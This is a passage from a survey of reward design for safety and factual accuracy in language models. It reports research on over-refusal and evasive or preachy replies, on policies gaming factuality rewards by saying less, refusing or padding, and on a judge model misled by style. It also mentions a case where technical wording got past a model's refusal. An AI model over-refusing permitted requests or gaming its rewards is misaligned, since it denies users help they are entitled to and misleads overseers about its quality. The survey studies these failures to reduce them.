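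Mixing datasets does not always cause this problem. When Bai and colleagues trained large reward models on the helpfulness and harmlessness data combined with comparisons of summaries, the models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone.

Collecting preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness separately made the trade-off between them adjustable, but workers never said how much helpfulness to give up for a given gain in harmlessness. Anthropic set that balance indirectly, through the number of comparisons of each kind, their weight in the loss, and the mix of prompts used in reinforcement learning.

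### Why the policies became evasive

Early in the project, many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help if a user expressed the slightest displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised for harmlessness and under-optimised for helpfulness. The policy's scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the very top of the range found in the comparison data, where the reward model had seen few examples, while its scores on helpfulness prompts were still well within the usual range.

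Harmlessness is easier to optimise than helpfulness because a policy that has learned to recognise harmful requests can answer almost all of them with "I can't answer that". Helpfulness has no such shortcut, because a good reply about tax returns is useless to someone asking about bread.

A better reply to a harmful request would explain what is wrong with it and perhaps try to change the user's mind, which Bai and colleagues called "hostage negotiation". Their data contained few examples of this because workers picked the more harmful reply at every turn, and the conversation continued from there. The reply treated as better in each pair was therefore only the less harmful of the two, often in a conversation that had already turned harmful. The reward model got plenty of evidence about what to avoid but very little about what a good reply would look like.

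Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, later checked how good the winning replies were. They read about 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness data and sorted them by the reply that had won:

| Winning reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Refused for safety reasons, or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer, for example with nonsense or by repeating the question | 44.5% |
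| Was still harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

The researchers labelled the conversations themselves, with one person per conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain, but acceptable replies were clearly a small minority. A reward model trained on these pairs is likely to score a confused non-answer highly.

Anthropic asked workers to pick the more harmful reply because it wanted to explore fully how its models could fail. In early trials, it had asked workers to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply, but some found this confusing and made mistakes. As a partial fix for evasiveness, Bai and colleagues used a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommended that others collect data in which workers choose the best reply.

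*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a later Anthropic paper, attributed more of the problem to the workers' preferences. It reported that crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts, and that an assistant could stay evasive for the rest of a conversation after one objectionable question. Partly in response, the paper's method replaced human harmlessness labels with AI judgements based on written principles. For its evaluations, Anthropic told workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies. This instruction narrowed the measured gap in harmlessness between the older assistant trained on both datasets and the one trained only to be helpful, so measured harmlessness depends partly on whether evaluators reward evasiveness.

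### Conflict between goals and conflict from data

Helpfulness and harmlessness would sometimes conflict even with perfect data. Askell and colleagues distinguished conflicts within one person's interests from conflicts between people. An honest answer may hurt the feelings of the person who asked for it. But if harming someone and failing to help them both count as acting against their interests, the assistant only has to choose the answer that serves them best. This approach can't resolve conflicts between people. If someone wants help building a bomb to use against others, an assistant can protect the others only by being unhelpful to that person.

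Refusing a safe request is different, because nobody gains from it. Chehbouni and colleagues tested how often HH-RLHF leads to this kind of refusal. They used DPO to train three older models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, none of which had undergone extensive safety training. They tested the models on XSTest, a set of dangerous prompts and safe prompts that sound dangerous. Models trained only on the helpfulness data refused about 0.1% of the safe prompts. Adding the harmlessness data raised this to 16–34%. Refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 0.1–1.4% to 44–63%.

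Some of the unnecessary refusals depended on which group a prompt mentioned. When the researchers inserted different identity terms into safe prompts, one model refused 92% of those mentioning African Americans and 20% of those with the word "older". Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, so a model can learn to associate them with danger. Removing every training example whose prompt contained an identity term reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but it reduced refusals of dangerous prompts in all three.

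The researchers counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the replies they counted may have been confused apologies rather than refusals. That would be consistent with the failed replies they had found in the training data. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of one model's outputs after training on both datasets, compared with 0.1% after training on helpfulness alone.

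HH-RLHF as a whole does not favour refusals. *SEAL* (2024) reports that refusals make up 4.8% of the preferred replies and 4.8% of the rejected ones. This average could hide opposite preferences in the two halves of the data, and the count may leave out non-answers that do not openly refuse.

Bai and colleagues accepted that their collection method had caused part of the tension, but they expected some of it to be real, with caution slightly reducing performance. Much of the later literature dropped this distinction. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 influential papers that cite the experiment and found that half attributed the trade-off to safety itself rather than to poor data or oversimplified goals.

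*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that indiscriminately excluding comparisons on which helpfulness and harmlessness disagree can make the trained policy worse. In its method, one pair of replies can receive separate labels for the two attributes, which HH-RLHF does not provide.

Developers have not eliminated unnecessary refusals. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies models' refusals of benign requests that sound harmful. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) gives a judge model a five-point scale for rating the severity of refusals. A partial refusal that offers a useful, safe alternative scores 2, while a refusal that lectures the user or blocks safe related requests scores 5. Anthropic's red-teaming workers had no way to record this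 difference.

### Conflict inside the reward model

Until recently, researchers had mostly studied this tension through models' behaviour. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, looked for its cause inside the models. They trained 54 reward models on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or both, using six base models and three random seeds for each combination. They tested these on 25 tasks from three public benchmarks, with 17 tasks related to helpfulness and eight to harmlessness.

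The mixed models often did worse than the specialists. To measure how much the mixed models had kept, Tanwar and Atanasova defined retention. If $C_H$, $C_S$ and $C_{HS}$ are the sets of test items that the helpful-only, harmless-only and mixed models get right, then

$$\text{retention} = \frac{|C_{HS} \cap (C_H \cup C_S)|}{|C_H \cup C_S|}.$$

Retention is the share of items that the mixed model gets right, out of those that at least one specialist gets right, so 48 out of 80 would be 0.6. It averaged 0.57 on helpfulness tasks and 0.62 on harmlessness tasks. It was high for simple behaviour, such as refusing offensive requests (0.87), and low on tests in which the more attractive answer is wrong (0.24 on one). Even when the mixed models chose correctly, their scores were closer to zero, so they gave a weaker training signal.

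A mixed model can have low retention and still be more accurate overall than either specialist. On XSTest, the harmless-only models were right on 99% of the prompts that should be refused but only 6% of those that should be answered. The helpful-only models scored 12% and 91%. Both specialists mostly applied one preference to every prompt, and each averaged about 52% across the two sets. The mixed models scored 86% and 64%, an average of 75%. Retention, however, compares them with a hypothetical judge that always uses the right specialist for each prompt.

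Next, Tanwar and Atanasova looked for the neurons responsible. For each reward model, they selected the 10% of neurons most active on its own training objective and ablated them, which means setting their activity to zero. In the harmless-only models, ablation lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised accuracy on helpfulness tasks. In the helpful-only models, it lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 5. They concluded that these neurons support the objective the model was trained on and inhibit the other.

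A simpler explanation for part of this pattern is that damaging a model tends to push its accuracy towards chance, which raises it if the model started below chance. After ablation, the harmless-only models fell from 99% to 71% on prompts that deserve a refusal and rose from 6% to 33% on those that deserve an answer, so both figures moved towards 50%. The gain on the second set therefore need not mean that the ablated neurons had been suppressing helpfulness in particular.

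The evidence about shared neurons is more direct. About half of the neurons selected in the two kinds of specialist model were the same, compared with 30% for random selections with the same number of neurons in each layer. Ablating the shared neurons in the mixed models lowered accuracy by 10 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one objective lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

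Shared neurons might simply carry information that both objectives need. To test this, the researchers used activation patching, which copies the activity of chosen neurons from one model into another. They patched the mixed models with activity from the helpful-only models, then separately with activity from the harmless-only models. The result scored +1 if the two patches changed accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they changed it in opposite directions.

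| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random comparison for shared | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Specific to one objective | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| Random comparison for specific | 0.00 | 0.02 |

On harmlessness tasks, the same neurons pushed the mixed models in opposite directions depending on which specialist the activity came from. This supports the researchers' conclusion that the two objectives compete for the same neurons. On helpfulness tasks, all the scores are near zero, so there is little evidence of such competition there. Training two networks would avoid sharing neurons. Llama 2 does this with two reward models, and Safe RLHF does it with a separate model for harm.

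### How far the results apply to larger models

The six base models were small: three versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters. Tanwar and Atanasova retrained every parameter to keep the networks easier to interpret, and this limited the size they could afford. Their accuracy figures on HH-RLHF, with each model tested on the kind of data it was trained on, suggest that size matters:

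| Base model | Helpful-only | Harmless-only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 70.3% | 70.6% | 64.4% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 72.8% | 72.3% | 68.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 74.5% | 73.8% | 73.2% |
| GPT-2 small | 69.2% | 70.3% | 64.9% |
| GPT-2 medium | 71.3% | 72.0% | 68.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 69.1% | 72.1% | 64.7% |

In SmolLM2, the mixed model's deficit shrinks from about 6 points to about 1 as the model grows, consistent with what Bai and colleagues found in models of up to 52 billion parameters. GPT-2 shows no such trend, but its largest version was unusual in other ways. For example, ablation barely affected it. The largest SmolLM2 also retained much more than the smallest on dangerous requests (0.69 versus 0.18), but only slightly more on one of the tests with misleadingly attractive answers (0.32 versus 0.24).

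These results don't show whether objectives still compete for neurons in reward models of the size developers now use, such as the 8-billion-parameter one in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*. A larger network may have enough capacity to keep the two sets of preferences apart, but more capacity wouldn't fix flaws in the preferences. The 36 harmless-only and mixed models all learned from harmlessness data full of failed replies, and Anthropic's policies were evasive even though they had trained against a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

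## Rewarding harmlessness from written rules

Anthropic left its red-teaming workers to decide what "harmful" meant, so its reward model could only learn a standard from their choices. Developers can instead write the standard down, which lets them change it by editing text and use a language model for most of the labelling. DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI published four designs of this kind between 2022 and 2025.

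### Asking about one rule at a time

DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow came first, in September 2022. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) wrote 23 rules for it, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening" and "Do not offer financial advice". The judges were still people, who each saw one rule, tried to talk the chatbot into breaking it, and recorded whether it had.

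The researchers used these records to train a rule model, which takes a conversation and the text of one rule and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. They trained a separate preference model on ordinary comparisons of replies. In reinforcement learning, the reward for each reply was its preference score plus its average score across the rules, along with automatic rewards for valid and concise text. The two models' scores had different ranges, so they rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation before adding them.

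An average can make a single violation look minor. A reply that certainly breaks one of 23 rules and certainly keeps the rest scores 22/23, or about 0.96, before rescaling. Sparrow used a harsher formula when choosing which of eight candidate replies to show the user. It multiplied the probabilities that the reply kept each rule, then took the nth root of the product, where n is the number of rules. With 23 rules, a reply that has only a 1% chance of having kept one rule scores 0.82, even if it certainly kept the others.

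Participants who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. The original model broke rules roughly three times as often, according to a DeepMind blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2022). Training on the preference score alone made replies more popular but increased rule violations. Glaese and colleagues measured helpfulness by how often people preferred Sparrow's replies, which does not show how often it refused safe requests (over-refusal).

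Sparrow did not get better at following the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. To protect participants' wellbeing, the researchers had collected less data on these rules, and Sparrow's web searches often found pages that supported replies the rules forbade.

Specific rules made judgements more consistent. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement between raters was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule, but 0.37 on whether it broke a general rule against harmful statements. A model that checked each rule was also better at detecting violations than one trained to give a single verdict of safe or unsafe, even when trained on half as much data. But at least 19 of the 566 conversations in which participants tried to provoke harm of any kind contained a harm that no specific rule covered.

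Rules about single conversations also miss patterns across many conversations. On ambiguous questions about social groups, Sparrow's training raised its bias score from 0.05 to 0.10, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always choosing the stereotype.

### Letting a model apply the principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues had a language model judge harmlessness. They wrote 16 principles and used them in two stages. In the first, a model trained only to be helpful answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites it. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, for example, the model first recommended taking small items at busy times. Its revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. They collected four successive revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts and fine-tuned a pretrained model on them, along with ordinary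 helpful answers.

The second stage replaces the human comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them using another randomly chosen principle. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label is the probability $p$ that the feedback model assigns to answer A, so the reward model's loss becomes

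$$-\,p \log \sigma(r_A - r_B) \;-\; (1-p)\log \sigma(r_B - r_A).$$

For a single pair, this loss is lowest when the gap $r_A - r_B$ equals $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The best gap is therefore 4.6 for a label of 0.99, but only 0.41 for a label of 0.6. This helps explain why, in the paper, limiting the labels to between 0.4 and 0.6 worked better when the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing. Without the limit, the model's probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the trained policies gave more extreme responses.

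Bai and colleagues trained one reward model on these AI comparisons and about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. Constitutional AI changes where the harmlessness labels come from but keeps the single-score reward.

Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both attributes. The paper describes the new policies as "virtually never evasive". Its rankings are based on crowdworkers' choices, which don't show how often each policy gave unsafe answers or refused safe requests. The crowdworkers were also told to prefer less evasive replies, which gave the new method some advantage.

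After too much training, some policies scolded users or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their answers to harmful prompts. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to help, though they did not measure the effect.

### Turning a policy into yes-or-no questions

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves the judge model to decide what harm is. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a more detailed method from OpenAI. A written policy first assigns each request one of three response types. Requests for criminal advice get a hard refusal, which is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. Users who talk about harming themselves get a soft refusal, which acknowledges their distress. The model should comply with safe requests,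 including ones that merely mention a dangerous subject.

The method then breaks good and bad behaviour into propositions, which are statements about an answer that are either true or false, such as "refuses" or "is judgemental". A judge model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true. These probabilities, multiplied by weights $w_i$, are added to the score of a reward model trained only on helpfulness:

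$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i.$$

Suppose a user asks how to build a bomb, which calls for a hard refusal. With made-up weights of +2 for "refuses", −2 for "is judgemental" and −3 for "contains disallowed content", three possible answers might score as follows:

| Answer | Helpfulness score | Refuses | Judgemental | Disallowed | Rule reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
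| Brief refusal | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 1.80 | 2.00 |
| Refusal with a lecture | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Instructions | 2.0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.95 | −2.75 | −0.75 |

The helpfulness score alone would put the instructions first and the brief refusal last. The rule reward reverses that order.

Mu and colleagues did not choose the weights by hand in their main experiments. They generated four answers of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts, then fitted the weights to put the answers in the right order. For each pair in which answer $a$ should beat answer $b$, the loss is

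$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1. In the example, the brief refusal leads the lecture by 1.4, so the loss is zero. If the weight on "is judgemental" were only −1, the lead would shrink to 0.55 and the loss would be 0.45. Fitting would then push the weight down to about −1.53, where the lead reaches 1.

The real system used 18 to 23 features per response type, some of which combined several propositions into grades such as "ideal". Fitting so few weights took a couple of minutes on a laptop. The main set of human labels covered 518 answers, and the researchers used it to refine the judge model's instructions.

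They compared three policies of roughly GPT-4's size. One learned from helpfulness data alone, one also from human safety labels, and one from the helpfulness data and the rule-based reward. Human evaluators, who were members of the research team but did not know which policy wrote each answer, judged answers to 353 prompts. A judge model graded a larger internal set:

| Training | Unsafe, human evaluation | Over-refusal, human evaluation | Unsafe, automated | Over-refusal, automated |
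|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 6.4% | 1.9% | 13.0% | 2.2% |
| Human safety labels | 0.0% | 15.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Rule-based reward | 2.7% | 3.0% | 6.1% | 5.1% |

The rule-based reward avoided most of the over-refusal but allowed more unsafe answers than human labels did. Results were similar on public prompts. On unsafe requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the rule-trained policy gave unsafe answers 4.0% of the time, compared with 0.2% for human labels and 30.7% for helpfulness data alone. It refused 0.5% of XSTest's safe prompts, compared with 4.5% for human labels. Mu and colleagues preferred the rule-trained policy because it had the best combined score (F1), which counts the two kinds of error equally. A developer more concerned about unsafe answers could reasonably prefer the policy trained on human labels.

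When asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball, the policy trained on human labels said it couldn't assist. An earlier version refused every safe request in the test because too few of its training comparisons ranked a helpful answer above a refusal. The researchers added more such comparisons before running the experiments in the table, which removed most of the over-refusal. The two kinds of feedback can also work together. In a smaller policy, adding the rule-based reward to the reward model trained on human labels cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points.

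OpenAI said in 2024 that it had used rule-based rewards since the launch of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

The rule-based reward still depends on deciding which requests to refuse. That is hard for dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example involving o3, an OpenAI model trained to refuse harmful requests. o3 supplied the full electrical specifications for igniting a firework compound from a distance when the request used technical language, but refused a request for the same information in plainer words.

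Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer. Supervised fine-tuning first teaches the model to choose between answering fully, giving only safe general guidance, and refusing with an explanation and alternatives. In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores how well the answer follows the safety policy, $s$, and another scores its helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

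$$r = h \cdot s.$$

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as suggesting a safe alternative. With made-up scores, full instructions might get $h = 0.95$ and $s = 0$, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal with $h = 0.1$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.1, and safe general guidance with $h = 0.6$ and $s = 1$ would get 0.6. Because the scores are multiplied, an answer with a safety score of zero gets no reward, however helpful it is. If they were added, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh a safety penalty. Minor violations get intermediate safety scores, so they lower the reward less than dangerous ones do.

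OpenAI rewrote its policy on illegal activity to match. The policy had depended on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, but now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may give a broad overview of how car thieves work, but not detailed guidance. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information.

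To isolate the effect of the new training, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, another OpenAI reasoning model, differing only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5, which differ in many other ways. Reviewers without access to OpenAI's policy judged answers to 2,000 real prompts on illegal activity:

| Comparison | Unsafe, refusal training | Unsafe, safe-completion | More helpful, refusal training | More helpful, safe-completion |
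|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair | 13% | 10% | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 | 15% | 10% | 32% | 56% |

The last two columns show how often reviewers found each model's answer more helpful, and the remaining comparisons were ties. The main results do not include a separate over-refusal rate.

A judge model also graded answers to about 9,000 prompts. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use requests and raised the helpfulness of safe answers to malicious requests by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Part of the helpfulness gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2, and concrete alternatives 3. The human reviewers' preference is better evidence because they applied their own judgement.

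The new training made unsafe answers to malicious requests about illegal activity slightly more common, although the researchers thought these failures were probably less severe. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Other developers and researchers have also moved beyond bare refusals. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of post-training research that rewards explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the refusal but makes it more constructive.

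### Longer guidance and finer scores in 2026

Anthropic now relies more on explained principles than on short rules. It published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and a new one in January 2026, partly because Claude struggled to apply the earlier guidelines to new situations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026). The new document is over 35,000 tokens long, according to Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026). It keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to create bioweapons. Anthropic uses it directly in training to generate synthetic data and rank responses, according to Azar's *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (2026). These uses resemble the two stages of the 2022 method.

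*SAVeR²* (2026) builds an itemised safety reward by adding together four component scores, three of which have adjustable weights. A judge model grades both the policy's reasoning and its final answer, and written scoring guidelines brought the judge's grades closer to those of human annotators. Giving one of the three adjustable components four times the weight of the other two made training unstable and lowered the final results.

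### Few authors and one judge

Written rules give the few people who write them a lot of influence. DeepMind's researchers wrote Sparrow's rules with advice from experts. Bai and colleagues described their choice of principles as "fairly ad hoc" and wanted a larger group of stakeholders to redevelop them. Mu and colleagues assumed that the relevant people had already agreed on a policy.

Human labelling spread this influence less widely than it might seem. About 20 people produced most of Anthropic's early comparisons, and OpenAI wrote the instructions its contractors followed. However, labellers can use their own judgement when a case doesn't fit the instructions. A critic of Sparrow quoted in VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn’t deploying its new AI chatbot* warned that a rule can be right in most cases but miss rare, sensitive ones. Labellers' judgement can also fail. In one OpenAI experiment,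 some labellers preferred answers that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't help users elsewhere.

A judge model adds its own errors. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT to compare answers, and its choices were right 78% of the time on open questions but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions. ChatGPT tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers even when they were wrong. After training on its choices, people preferred the policy's answers more often in comparisons, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. Checking answers against known solutions improved the labels and turned that loss into a gain of 2.08 points. The experiment used an older judge and mostly tested helpfulness, but style could also mislead a judge of harmlessness.

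Better judges reduce the problem. In Mu and colleagues' tests, average accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% for the smallest judge model to 94% for the largest, and policies trained with larger judges refused fewer safe requests. But even the largest correctly judged whether an answer fully complied with a request only 83% of the time. A single judge may also repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and the policy can learn to exploit it, whereas mistakes by independent labellers partly cancel out.

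The main argument for written rules is that people can read, dispute and revise them. There is fairly good evidence that rules are easier to revise than human labels. Bai and colleagues could respond to preachy answers by rewriting principles, and Mu and colleagues could correct a faulty proposition for all their data at once. Fixing human labels may require discarding them or collecting new ones.

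Outsiders can dispute rules only if developers publish them. In late 2025, a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long document describing its values. Anthropic confirmed that it had used the document in training, but did not publish the full constitution until January 2026. Anyone may now read and reuse that text. But the wording of a policy doesn't fully determine how a model behaves. Mu and colleagues kept their policy the same but changed the balance between unsafe answers and over-refusal by altering the proportion of training prompts that called for a refusal.

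## Rewarding factual accuracy

Preference comparisons reward truth only when labellers notice errors, and Hosking and colleagues found that labellers often miss errors in assertive answers. A long answer may make dozens of claims, and checking them all by hand is too expensive for reinforcement learning. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate of about $4 per answer.

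Replacing the labellers with a judge model does not solve the problem if the judge rates overall quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on ratings from such a judge, and the share of wrong claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale.

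An early remedy was to show labellers the evidence. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) searched the web and cited passages from the pages it found, and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported its answers with verbatim quotations. Labellers could then compare a claim with the cited passage instead of researching it themselves. But people still had to do the checking, and a quotation shows only that some page supports the claim, not that the page is right.

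### Scoring an answer claim by claim

Later methods automate the check in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won two Nobel Prizes" becomes two claims.
2. A search engine finds passages related to each claim.
3. A language model reads each claim with its passages and decides whether they support it.
4. The number of supported claims, $F$, divided by the total number of claims, $T$, gives the answer's precision.

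An answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 has a precision of 0.90. This score normally applies to the whole answer, but in 2023 Wu and colleagues trained a model to mark factual errors sentence by sentence.

Researchers first built such pipelines to evaluate finished models. One of them, VeriScore, took about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues ran its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs and cut the time to less than five seconds.

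A true claim counts as wrong if the search finds no support for it. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 300 claims. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A policy trained on this score therefore loses reward for many true statements. The choice of evidence also matters, since checking biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered precision by about 20 points.

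### Precision and saying less

A response with a single correct claim has a precision of 1. Adding another claim raises expected precision only if the new claim is more likely to be right than the average claim already there. A policy with a precision of 0.90 can therefore raise its score without learning anything, by dropping claims that are less than 90% likely to be right.

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a reward that gave 1 point if every claim in an answer was supported and 0 otherwise, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. On questions about a supplied document, the share of correct claims from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 83.6% to 93.1%, but the number of claims per answer fell from 8.5 to 4.2. The number of correct claims per answer therefore fell from about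 seven to four. On a set of biography questions, the model also learned to refuse about 30% of the time, and the evaluation counted a refusal as a fully correct answer.

The natural complement to precision is recall, the share of relevant facts that an answer includes. Nobody has a complete list of the relevant facts for an open question, so a common workaround is to pick a target number of claims $K$ and set recall to $F/K$, up to a maximum of 1. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, then rewards answers that do well on both. The choice of $K$ is somewhat arbitrary, and Amatya and colleagues found that changing it could move F1 by more than 0.1 for identical answers. Rewarding coverage can also increase errors. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that training customer-support agents with F1 produced more text answers and a better match with the customer's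 intent than training with precision alone, but also more hallucinations.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used separate terms for precision, detail and relevance:

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the reference answer}].$$

The last term is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. It was added because early versions scored well on the other two terms by giving correct but irrelevant facts. For example, when asked who Leon Wildes was, one model said that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

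They trained Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters using different weights and averaged the results over six sets of questions. GPT-4o judged how often each trained model's answer beat the original's:

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
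| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The model with the best precision had the worst win rate, because it padded its answers with true but irrelevant statements. The researchers' main model was rewarded for precision and relevance, with no separate term for detail. It still gave more detail than the original model, probably in part because of the 1 added to the denominator of the precision reward. Amatya and colleagues point out that this 1 favours longer answers at the same precision. When every claim is correct, an answer with one claim earns 0.50, one with nine earns 0.90 and one with 49 earns 0.98.

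These gains have not yet been reproduced independently. Amatya and colleagues reran the method with a tenth of the published training and updated only a small set of added parameters. Precision on biographies rose from 35.8% to 36.9%, and the number of supported claims fell. That run was too short to refute the original result. But when they trained one Llama model with each of five published factuality methods, none substantially improved its performance on a common set of tests. One method had the highest precision on biographies because its answers were about one sentence long and contained 0.4 supported claims on average.

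### Recall against what the model already knows

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the arbitrary target with a checklist for each question. To build it, they sampled eight answers from the pretrained model, extracted the claims, checked them against Wikipedia and kept the important ones that Wikipedia supported. During training, a model marks each item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. If an answer gets six of ten items right, contradicts one and omits three, its recall is 6/10 and its precision on the checklist is 6/7.

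The checklist can't catch errors in claims it doesn't cover, so a small truthfulness model scores every claim in the answer. The model was trained on claims that Wikipedia either supports or refutes. Neither the checklist nor the model needs a search during training, and scoring an answer took about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for VeriScore.

The weights on the three parts had a large effect on a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. In this table, recall and precision come from one benchmark (LongWiki) and the win rate against the pretrained model from another (LongFact):

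| Weights: recall, checklist precision, truthfulness | Recall | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.661 | 0.435 | – |
| 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% |
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% |

Rewarding truthfulness alone nearly halved recall. With all three parts of the reward, precision rose by about 12 points and recall rose slightly. The high win rates are less impressive than they look because the comparison was with a pretrained model guided only by ten examples in its prompt.

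A checklist can also come from outside the model. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, used rubrics listing the key points a good answer should cover. Their combined reward gave a weight of 0.5 to whether every sentence was supported, 0.4 to coverage of the key points and 0.1 to a judge's preference over the original model's answer. For Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the results were:

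| Reward | Fully supported answers | Key-point coverage | Claims per answer | Creative-writing win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 | 20.8% |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Key points only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 | 37.6% |
| Combined | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 | 29.2% |

Training on support alone made the model worse at creative writing, where there is little to verify. The combined reward improved all three measures of quality but lost most of the gain in support. It produced a better trade-off in an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, raising the share of fully supported answers from 20.6% to 38.2% and coverage from 0.364 to 0.461. None of the rewards could give the models knowledge they lacked. When the trained Qwen models wrote biographies from memory, more than 99% of their answers contained at least one unsupported claim.

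### Graded and all-or-nothing rewards

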